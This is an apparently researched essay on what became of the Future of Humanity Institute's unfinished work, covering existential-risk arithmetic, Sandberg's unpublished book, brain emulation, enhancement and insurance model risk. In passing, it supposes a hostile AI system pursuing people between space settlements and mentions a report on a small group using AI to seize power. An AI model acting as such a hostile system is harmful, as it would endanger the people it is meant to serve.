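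The argument depends on strong ethical assumptions, including that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs. With a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 2,000 years from now would count about 400 million times less than a life today. Another assumption is that creating additional happy people is good. Someone who cares only about people who already exist would ignore the trillions of unborn. Bostrom pointed out that such a person has more reason to want faster technological progress, because it might greatly extend the lives of people now alive.

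David Thorstad, then at the Global Priorities Institute, showed that the argument fails if the risk of extinction stays high. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 19% would add only five years to that expectation, because humanity would probably still die out within a few centuries. The ten-million-year figure therefore requires the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there.

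Armstrong and Sandberg's 2012 technical report on backup copies gives one reason to think a civilisation might survive indefinitely. Suppose each settlement has a 50% chance of being destroyed in any century, independently of the others, and the survivors replace the ones that are lost. With 20 settlements, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is about one in a million. A civilisation that keeps adding settlements has some chance of surviving indefinitely, even if it grows so slowly that it has only 20 after a thousand centuries and 40 after a million. But extra settlements would offer much less protection if disasters were not independent, as when a hostile AI system could follow people from one settlement to the next.

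Speed and safety also affect each other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, while an intern at FHI, worked with Philip Trammell on an economic model of growth and existential risk. In the model, people spend more on safety as they become richer, so faster growth can shorten the most dangerous period and reduce the total risk. If that is right, a long delay could itself be dangerous, and simply comparing years with percentage points omits the important effect of growth on risk.

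### Sandberg's unfinished book

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Sandberg said that he started *Grand Futures* in November 2016. He had given a talk at a leadership school, and the participants were taking silent walks on a Dutch beach to think about their vision. He realised that he could put his research together in a book instead of scattering it across many papers, and he began to sketch chapters that afternoon. Friends later told him to cut the first third, which explained how to solve all the world's problems. By the time of the interview, the draft was 1,400 pages long.

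The book is about what a civilisation could achieve if it survived and physics were the only constraint. Sandberg asks how much energy, matter and computation would be available, how far people could spread, and how long they could last. He mostly postpones the question of which achievements would be good.

His method is exploratory engineering, which Drexler pioneered. It uses known physics to work out what a technology could do, even if nobody can build it yet. A design that breaks no physical law shows that a capability is possible, and the laws set an upper limit. Neither shows what people will choose to do. The hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea treated this method as the book's main theme in a 2023 conversation.

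The limits allow very different futures. In one that Sandberg described to 80,000 Hours, people settle other galaxies and, long after the last stars have burned out, draw energy from matter falling into black holes. In another, humanity turns itself into software and runs on solar panels covering part of the Sahara, with little effect on the rest of the planet. He thought the second might not last, because somebody would eventually want to explore space.

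A listener asked how any of this could matter to decisions today. Sandberg first answered that people need hope, and that a future which could be very good is worth more effort to save. He also wanted to find out which opportunities expire. Other galaxy clusters will be out of reach in a few hundred billion years, for example, and he thought there might be earlier deadlines. A civilisation would also need to agree on rules before spreading across galaxies, because a message from one side to the other could then take a billion years.

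The book's hope is easier to defend than its practical relevance. As Bostrom's argument implies, almost all the deadlines Sandberg mentioned are so distant that a delay of a thousand years would make no difference. The more useful results are probably those on survival, such as whether settlements could protect each other or whether attackers would have the advantage in space.

Sandberg also suggested that better minds might discover kinds of value that humans cannot imagine, just as consciousness, and later a sense of justice, appeared only when there were brains that could support them. He compared humanity to primordial slime that considers photosynthesis the highest good. This possibility is a reason to keep options open, but it also makes it harder to say how much a grand future would be worth, and physics cannot solve that problem.

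### The parts already in print

Parts of the programme appeared as papers. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg examined how a civilisation could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. They proposed taking apart Mercury to build solar collectors around the Sun. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy, or about 4 billion galaxies for probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light. The result makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling, since even one early civilisation could have spread very widely.

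Drexler, Ord and Sandberg addressed that puzzle in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Earlier estimates usually multiplied together single best guesses for the chance of each step from lifeless planets to civilisations. In a simplified example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and each of nine steps has a one in ten chance. The expected number of civilisations is 100, so an empty galaxy seems almost impossible. But if each chance could be anything from zero to one in five, the average is still 100, yet the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. Real uncertainty about the origin of life is much greater, so finding no sign of other civilisations should not be very surprising.

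In 2016, Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković set out the "aestivation hypothesis" in another paper. Erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, so they argued that an advanced civilisation might sleep for an immense time and then do up to 10^30 times as much computing with the same resources. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that they had assumed a computer could get rid of its waste entropy only into the background of space. Today's universe has many other places to put it, so waiting brings no such gain. Specialists could find and correct this error because the idea was in a paper of its own, whereas results that exist only in a 1,400-page draft have not been tested in this way.

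Sandberg has also given talks based on the book. The Foresight Institute advertised one as a "cherry-picked selection" about what becomes possible just after a civilisation overcomes its present problems. Readers can learn the book's main themes from the talks and interviews, but they cannot check the calculations behind them.

### A book that is always about to appear

In April 2023 the hosts of Hear This Idea called the book "upcoming". A year later, Sandberg's final report described it as unpublished, and Ough then wrote that Sandberg would publish it soon. It still seems to be unpublished in December 2026, ten years after the walk on the beach. No account explains the delay, though a manuscript of that length would be slow to edit, especially if Sandberg was still adding to it.

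Sandberg now works at the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, a new centre at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. *Neurotech*, an episode of the podcast unNatural Selection, introduces him as a researcher at the institute and lists AI, ethics, forecasting and the search for extraterrestrial life among his subjects. In his reflections on the closure, Sandberg named Mimir among the organisations he hoped would resemble FHI without thinking alike. He suspected that FHI had developed a shared picture of the future that needed more constant challenge.

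*Grand Futures* is more likely to be finished than most of FHI's incomplete work, because its author is still active, has a suitable job and has already written most of it. However, its completion depends almost entirely on him. Friends and interviewers have seen parts of the draft, but there is no known co-author who could finish it.

### The list of questions

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended a list by Sandberg, but it was not a set of instructions for continuing FHI's work. The reader's link probably led to *The most important questions and problems* (Stafforini, 2017), a collection of such lists by many people and organisations. The collection has an entry for Sandberg, and the reader also recommended "the other items in that post", which fits a collection better than a single list.

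The list itself is a blog post, Sandberg's *Best problems to work on?*, which he wrote while FHI was open. It refers to an article Hanson published in February 2017, so it cannot be older than that. Sandberg had been asked what the world's most important problems were, and he named three very broad ones:

- **Collective epistemic systems**, meaning the ways in which societies gather information, filter it and make decisions
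- **Ageing**, which he said killed 100,000 people a day
- **Existential risk**, with nuclear war as the most urgent danger, then biotechnology, then AI

People have worked on all three since then. On the first, Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argued in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought that developers should speed up AI tools for forecasting, judgement and coordination. Cotton-Barratt came from FHI, so this is partly a continuation of its work. Work on ageing has grown independently, and one company, Altos Labs, started in 2022 with $3 billion. Progress on existential risk has not followed Sandberg's order. AI has attracted a great deal of money and many researchers, while the MacArthur Foundation, a major funder of nuclear policy, decided in 2021 to leave the field. Sandberg had accepted that AI might be the top priority for a group like FHI, because so few others were working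 on it at the time.

Stafforini's collection also links to a 2014 MIRI interview, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, in which Sandberg suggested specific follow-up studies to *Eternity in Six Hours*. Researchers could measure how many large particles there are between stars and galaxies, since even a grain of dust can destroy a fast-moving probe. They could also compare ways of storing energy for very long journeys. In 2017, Thiem Hoang and colleagues studied the dust problem for a proposed mission to a nearby star. Their work covers gas and dust within our galaxy, so it answers only part of Sandberg's question.

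A proper handover list might not have achieved much either. *A central directory for open research questions* (Aird, 2020) links to dozens of lists, including some by FHI researchers. In December 2021, Aird wrote that he knew of no definite case in which someone had used the directory to choose a project and then finished it. Another researcher had found that nobody volunteered for the projects on his list, and thought people struggled to stay motivated when working alone on somebody else's question. One reader did say that the directory guided his choice of research, and Aird is unlikely to have heard about every project. Still, the evidence suggests that people taking on unfinished work need a salary, a mentor and colleagues more than they need a list of projects.

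### Bostrom and Ord

Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, dates from August 2023, the month Oxford cleared him and eight months before FHI closed. It is named after FHI's subject but seems to be mainly a base for his own research. He told Ough that *Deep Utopia* (2024), about a world in which superintelligent AI has gone well, might be his last book, because books take years to write and advanced AI may arrive soon.

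His recent papers are shorter but still wide-ranging. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that powerful beings elsewhere, such as advanced aliens, may follow shared norms, and that humanity should build AI systems that would respect those norms. The more practical *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) considers letting companies build human-level AI under government regulation while investors around the world buy shares in them, so that many countries have a stake in the result.

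*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) returns to the choice between speed and safety discussed in *Astronomical Waste*, but counts only people who are already alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent AI would either kill everyone or extend their lives to about 1,400 years. By this simple measure, building it would be worthwhile even with a 97% chance of death, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. More realistic versions of the calculation allow for safety research and for the possibility that extra years matter less as life gets longer. In these versions, the best choice is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

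The result depends heavily on the decision to leave out future generations. If they count, longer lives would not come close to justifying a 97% chance of extinction, and the 2003 argument for caution applies again. Such sensitivity to one ethical assumption is typical of macrostrategy as FHI practised it. Bostrom has therefore continued FHI's kind of open-ended work, but without a comparable group to challenge it.

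Ord has continued some of this work alongside his job in AI governance. His chapter *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* treats history as a curve of value over time and compares different ways of changing it. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) applies this approach to the common view that faster progress is good because every later benefit arrives sooner. If humanity ends on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year adds a year at the most advanced stage. If faster progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity in effect skips a year. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and this uncertainty weakens the case for faster progress.

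### Forethought and the Global Priorities Institute

Forethought is the closest thing FHI has to a successor. It includes several people from FHI, among them Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, and Hadshar, who managed the Research Scholars Programme. Forethought's *Longtermism* (2025) says that concern for future generations is a major motive for its research and that rapid progress in AI could force decisions with lasting consequences. The page also proposes projects in basic ethics, such as working out which moral theories support concern for the very long term.

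In 2025 Will MacAskill, one of the institute's former researchers, argued in the essay series *Better Futures* that people who think about the long term have concentrated too much on survival. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of what it could, making survival certain would add 2% of the value of the best possible future. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. The numbers are only illustrative, and the larger problem may be harder to solve. But if MacAskill is right, the usual lesson of *Astronomical Waste*, to minimise existential risk, is too simple unless "risk" also covers futures that are merely disappointing.

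Forethought also published a report that year, co-written by Hadshar, on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought has thus taken up the two subjects from Dafoe's 2018 agenda that GovAI has mostly left alone, permanent tyranny and the kind of future people should want. It does open-ended work like FHI's, but it chooses most of its questions because of AI, so a 1,400-page book about the physical limits of civilisation would be an odd project there.

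The Global Priorities Institute was always narrower in its methods, concentrating on academic papers in philosophy and economics. An early agenda put longtermism first among its themes. The institute worked out FHI's ideas in a form that journals would accept. Thorstad's objection shows the advantage of this, because it is a calculation that makes a vague doubt about *Astronomical Waste* precise.

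The Global Priorities Institute published its *GPI Philosophy Research Agenda* in November 2024, about eight months before the institute closed. The agenda was meant to attract philosophers from many backgrounds, so others can still use it, but Oxford no longer has an institute devoted to it. *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Thorstad and two colleagues, appeared in 2025. It includes Ord's chapter on trajectories, which Sandberg's final report had dated to 2023.

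### Moral uncertainty and observer selection effects

Researchers at several institutions have worked on how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is true. Ord wrote the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with MacAskill and Krister Bykvist, who is affiliated with the Stockholm institute that Sandberg joined. In 2024 Rethink Priorities released a tool based on Bostrom's moral parliament, which shows donors how delegates representing different moral theories would divide a charity budget.

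Observer selection effects, the biases that arise because some events leave nobody to observe them, are less secure. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall faced this problem in 2019 when they estimated the natural risk of human extinction. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. People can only look back on a history of survival, which could bias the estimate. The researchers tested several models of this bias and concluded that it was unlikely to change their result much.

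FHI researchers had earlier called the bias an "anthropic shadow" and warned that it could make catastrophes look rarer than they are. Teruji Thomas of the Global Priorities Institute, which has since closed, argued in 2024 that the anthropic shadow does not have this effect. Individual philosophers and physicists can still pursue the question, but no organisation seems to have made it a main subject.

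## Brain emulation, human enhancement and insurance risk

FHI began dropping subjects long before Oxford closed it, a practice Sandberg describes as deliberate. Staff looked for a neglected topic, did enough work to show that progress was possible, drew in other researchers, and moved on once work on it could continue without them. He compares the institute to a greenhouse for seedlings. A small group makes the most difference where nobody else is working, so it should leave a field once others arrive.

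Sandberg wrote this in 2024, when it was natural to see past departures as part of a plan. The work on brain emulation, human enhancement and insurance risk gives his account some support, but only the insurance project went to a named successor.

### The brain emulation roadmap

On 26 and 27 May 2007, FHI held a workshop in Oxford on what it would take to copy a human brain into software. The participants came from neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology, and they postponed discussion of ethics and the philosophy of mind. FHI had sent them a draft paper in advance. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) combined that draft with the participants' additions in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which they also described as a first draft.

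They distinguished an emulation from a simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that make it do so. Building one would take three steps:

1. Scan a preserved brain, probably by cutting it into very thin slices and imaging them in enough detail to show the connections between cells.
2. Translate the images into a software model by tracing each cell, finding its connections and estimating how it behaves.
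3. Run the model on a computer, with a simulated body and surroundings.

Nobody would need to understand how a brain produces thought. It would be enough to know how the parts work and how they connect.

The plan depends on "scale separation", meaning that below some level of detail, the finer workings no longer matter. A programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its chips, because only the logic matters. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom listed 11 possible levels, and most of the workshop's participants expected the right one to be among the three shown here.

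| What the model includes | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks of neurons that fire | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each cell | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Cell chemistry as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

These dates cover only computing power, and an emulation would also need the scan and the software model. The dates are also rough. The inputs for the first row multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure, and using 10^19 would delay that row's dates by about four to six years. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the brain at the electrical level is detailed enough.

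They also set milestones for emulation, starting with a worm that has 302 neurons, then insects or snails, mice, larger mammals and finally humans. One proposed test was to train an animal before scanning its brain, then check whether the emulation remembered the training.

FHI had no laboratory, so other people had to do the experiments. Its researchers wrote a few more papers on the feasibility, ethics and safety of emulation, and Robin Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about the economy that copied minds might create. In 2023 FHI and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on ambitious technologies, held another workshop in Oxford. Many of the original participants returned to review progress since 2007. According to Sandberg, many of the "blue-sky visions" of 2007 had become practical reality.

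### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

That is true of many of the tools but not yet of emulation itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) measured the field's progress since the roadmap. Researchers have now mapped every connection in several adult fruit fly brains. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But nobody has yet recorded every individual signal from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Without such recordings, it is hard to work out how the mapped cells behave or to check that a model is right.

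Even $100 per neuron is far too expensive for a human brain, because the roadmap's 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that the human labour to correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

The roadmap's forecast of the main computing problem is also out of date. Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be harder to achieve than storage, but Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the speed of moving data between processors to be the main hardware limits for models of mammal brains. Nobody has yet settled the question of scale separation, meaning which biological details an emulation needs, so researchers cannot be sure which data to collect.

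Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

Current work still uses the roadmap, though more for its concepts than for its data. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt its distinction between simulation and emulation. They illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, has been working on a revised roadmap. Liu and Writer's popular video, *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, mostly follows the original. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which is about whether emulations could arrive in time to make advanced AI safer, relies mainly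 on the 2025 report.

Some people also cite the roadmap for claims it may not contain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to it an estimate of a 50% chance of emulation by 2064. The roadmap's tables give dates for affordable hardware, not probabilities of success, so the figure may come from a later source, such as Sandberg's 2014 simulation of how the technology might develop.

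Of the four outcomes, independent take-up best describes what happened to FHI's brain emulation work. Sandberg connects that work to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which he contributed to and praises on its project page. But other people wrote the report, with money from another foundation, and FHI's closure did not interrupt them.

### Human enhancement

FHI's first big project was ENHANCE. From the start, its Oxford team included both FHI and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a slightly older group in the same building. The team studied cognitive enhancement, which means improving abilities such as memory and attention.

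One of the best-known results from those years was Bostrom and Ord's "reversal test" (2006). Suppose someone objects to a safe drug that would make everyone slightly more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. If not, the objector needs to explain why the present level is the best. Otherwise the objection may just be a preference for the way things are. There can be good explanations, such as that any change would be costly or risky, so the test can show which objections still need an argument, but it doesn't prove that enhancement is right.

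FHI began to wind down the programme around 2010 because, as Sandberg writes in the final report, the debate had stalled and other subjects were more urgent. The end of EU funding must also have made enhancement easier to leave, though he doesn't give that as a reason.

Enhancement stopped being a main programme at FHI, but individual researchers continued the work on a smaller scale. Sandberg joined Julian Savulescu, Brian Earp and others, often with the Uehiro Centre, in studying drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic attachment. Such drugs could help someone leave an abusive partner, but people might also use them to try to change someone's sexual orientation. Bostrom and Shulman published their paper on embryo selection in 2014, and Elise Bohan, another FHI researcher, wrote a popular book about transhumanism in 2022. The Uehiro Centre's researchers had worked on enhancement all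 along, so the centre did not need to take it over.

### Insurers that share a model

Catastrophes are too rare for insurers to price from recent claims alone. Most insurers therefore use computer models, usually from one of a few specialist companies, to estimate how often disasters will happen and how much damage they will do. Amlin worried that a serious error in a popular model could ruin many insurers at once, much as shared assumptions about American mortgages had spread losses through banks in 2008. It gave FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study the problem.

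When insurers use different models, small failures are more common but industry-wide disasters are much rarer. Suppose there are ten insurers, and each model has a 1% chance per year of an error bad enough to bankrupt every company using it. If all ten use the same model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail together. If each uses a different model and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one fails rises to almost 10%, but the chance that three or more fail in the same year is only about one in 9,000. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

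Real models are not fully independent, because their makers often rely on the same historical records. FHI and Amlin examined this and other causes of dependence with the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, a group of insurers, brokers, model companies and regulators. Its *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* (2015) argued that regulation could make the problem worse. European rules required a regulator to approve any internal model that an insurer used to set its minimum capital, which discouraged alternatives. Staff also tend to check a result carefully only when it looks wrong, so they miss errors that produce an expected answer.

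### The 2015 scorecard

The working party designed a scorecard that a company could use to examine its own habits. The company rates itself from 0 to 5 on ten factors, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and divides by five. The worst possible score is 100. The heaviest weights, 14 each, go to relying on too few models, insuring too few kinds of risk, and working in very competitive markets. The weights came from expert opinion, an FHI simulation of the insurance market and a pilot study of underwriters, the people who decide which risks to insure and at what price.

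In the working party's fictional example, a company's score improves from 61.6 to 57.8 in a year because new models reach the market, which cuts the rating for dependence on a few suppliers from 5 to 3. Without that cut, the score would have worsened slightly to 62.2, partly because the company had concentrated its business on fewer kinds of risk. A company's score could therefore improve even if its own decisions got worse.

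The working party advised against using the scorecard to compare companies or make decisions, since people would learn to game it. The scorecard was mainly meant to make staff think about how they used models. The advice was sensible, but it makes the scorecard's influence hard to trace, because a company that filled it in privately had no reason to publish the result. It is unclear whether any insurer used it regularly.

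The pilot study's results were less worrying than Amlin had feared. Sandberg gave underwriters realistic cases, sometimes with a model's estimate or the market price and sometimes without. MS Amlin, as the insurer later became, reported that they relied less on the models than expected and tended to ignore the market price when judging risk. But this was only a pilot, and the account of how well underwriters did their jobs came from the company that had paid for the research. Even skilled underwriters would give limited protection if most of them started from the same wrong model.

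### What the next group did with the insurance work

FHI handed the research over to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford (INET Oxford), which uses complexity science to study the economy. INET Oxford's *Systemic risk of modelling in the insurance sector* lists FHI's client Amlin as its partner and FHI's Sandberg as an outside collaborator.

In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) built a much larger version of the example, with ten insurers that sold policies, bought reinsurance, paid dividends and sometimes went bankrupt. They ran the simulation 400 times with one shared model, then repeated the same catastrophes with two, three and four models. The number of events in which more than 10% of companies failed fell from 4,212 with one model to 1,561 with four, a 63% drop. Using more models also left fewer risks uninsured.

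The size of the benefit depends partly on how the models were set up. Each model underestimated the danger in a different region. Real models would share some errors, so adding more of them would probably help less.

Heinrich and colleagues measured the danger by counting bankruptcies and unpaid claims, not with FHI's scorecard. In their survey of earlier simulations of this kind, they name three lines of work but not the one FHI had used to set the scorecard's weights. INET Oxford seems to have taken over FHI's question without its tools. It did publish its own code, and a journal published the study in 2021.

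Meanwhile, the industry moved toward using fewer models. In a survey of insurers in Bermuda that Heinrich and colleagues cite, the share using only one company's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, and the share using three fell from 21% to zero. After the study came out, Cundy asked regulators what they were doing, and reported their answers in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*. Neither the British nor the European regulator credited FHI's work. The British regulator said it already tested whether insurers relied too heavily on one outside model. The European regulator denied that its rules discouraged variety, but said it was exploring open-source models.

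The insurance project best fits the third outcome, in which others took up the work, though "independently" is too strong a word because the client and Sandberg were both still involved.

### Planned handover and forced closure

The insurance work fared better than most of the institute's unfinished projects because INET Oxford took it over. INET Oxford had a willing client and its own staff, and it could still ask Sandberg about the earlier research. The pandemic forecasters, by contrast, had no organisation that could accept their funder's money in time.

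The comparison is a little unfair to the projects still running in 2024, because the closure interrupted people in the middle of their work and they then went to different employers. FHI had already published its main results on enhancement and insurance when it moved on from those subjects, and Sandberg stayed at Oxford for years afterwards.

Of the three areas, brain emulation left the most useful record, although FHI never formally handed the work to anyone. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which dates from FHI's third year, set out their conclusions, their assumptions, the main uncertainties and the kinds of experiment that could resolve them. Newcomers could therefore see what remained to be done, but it took 17 years for a team to publish a full update. Sandberg's final report has no list of open projects, and he could have used the roadmap as a model for one.
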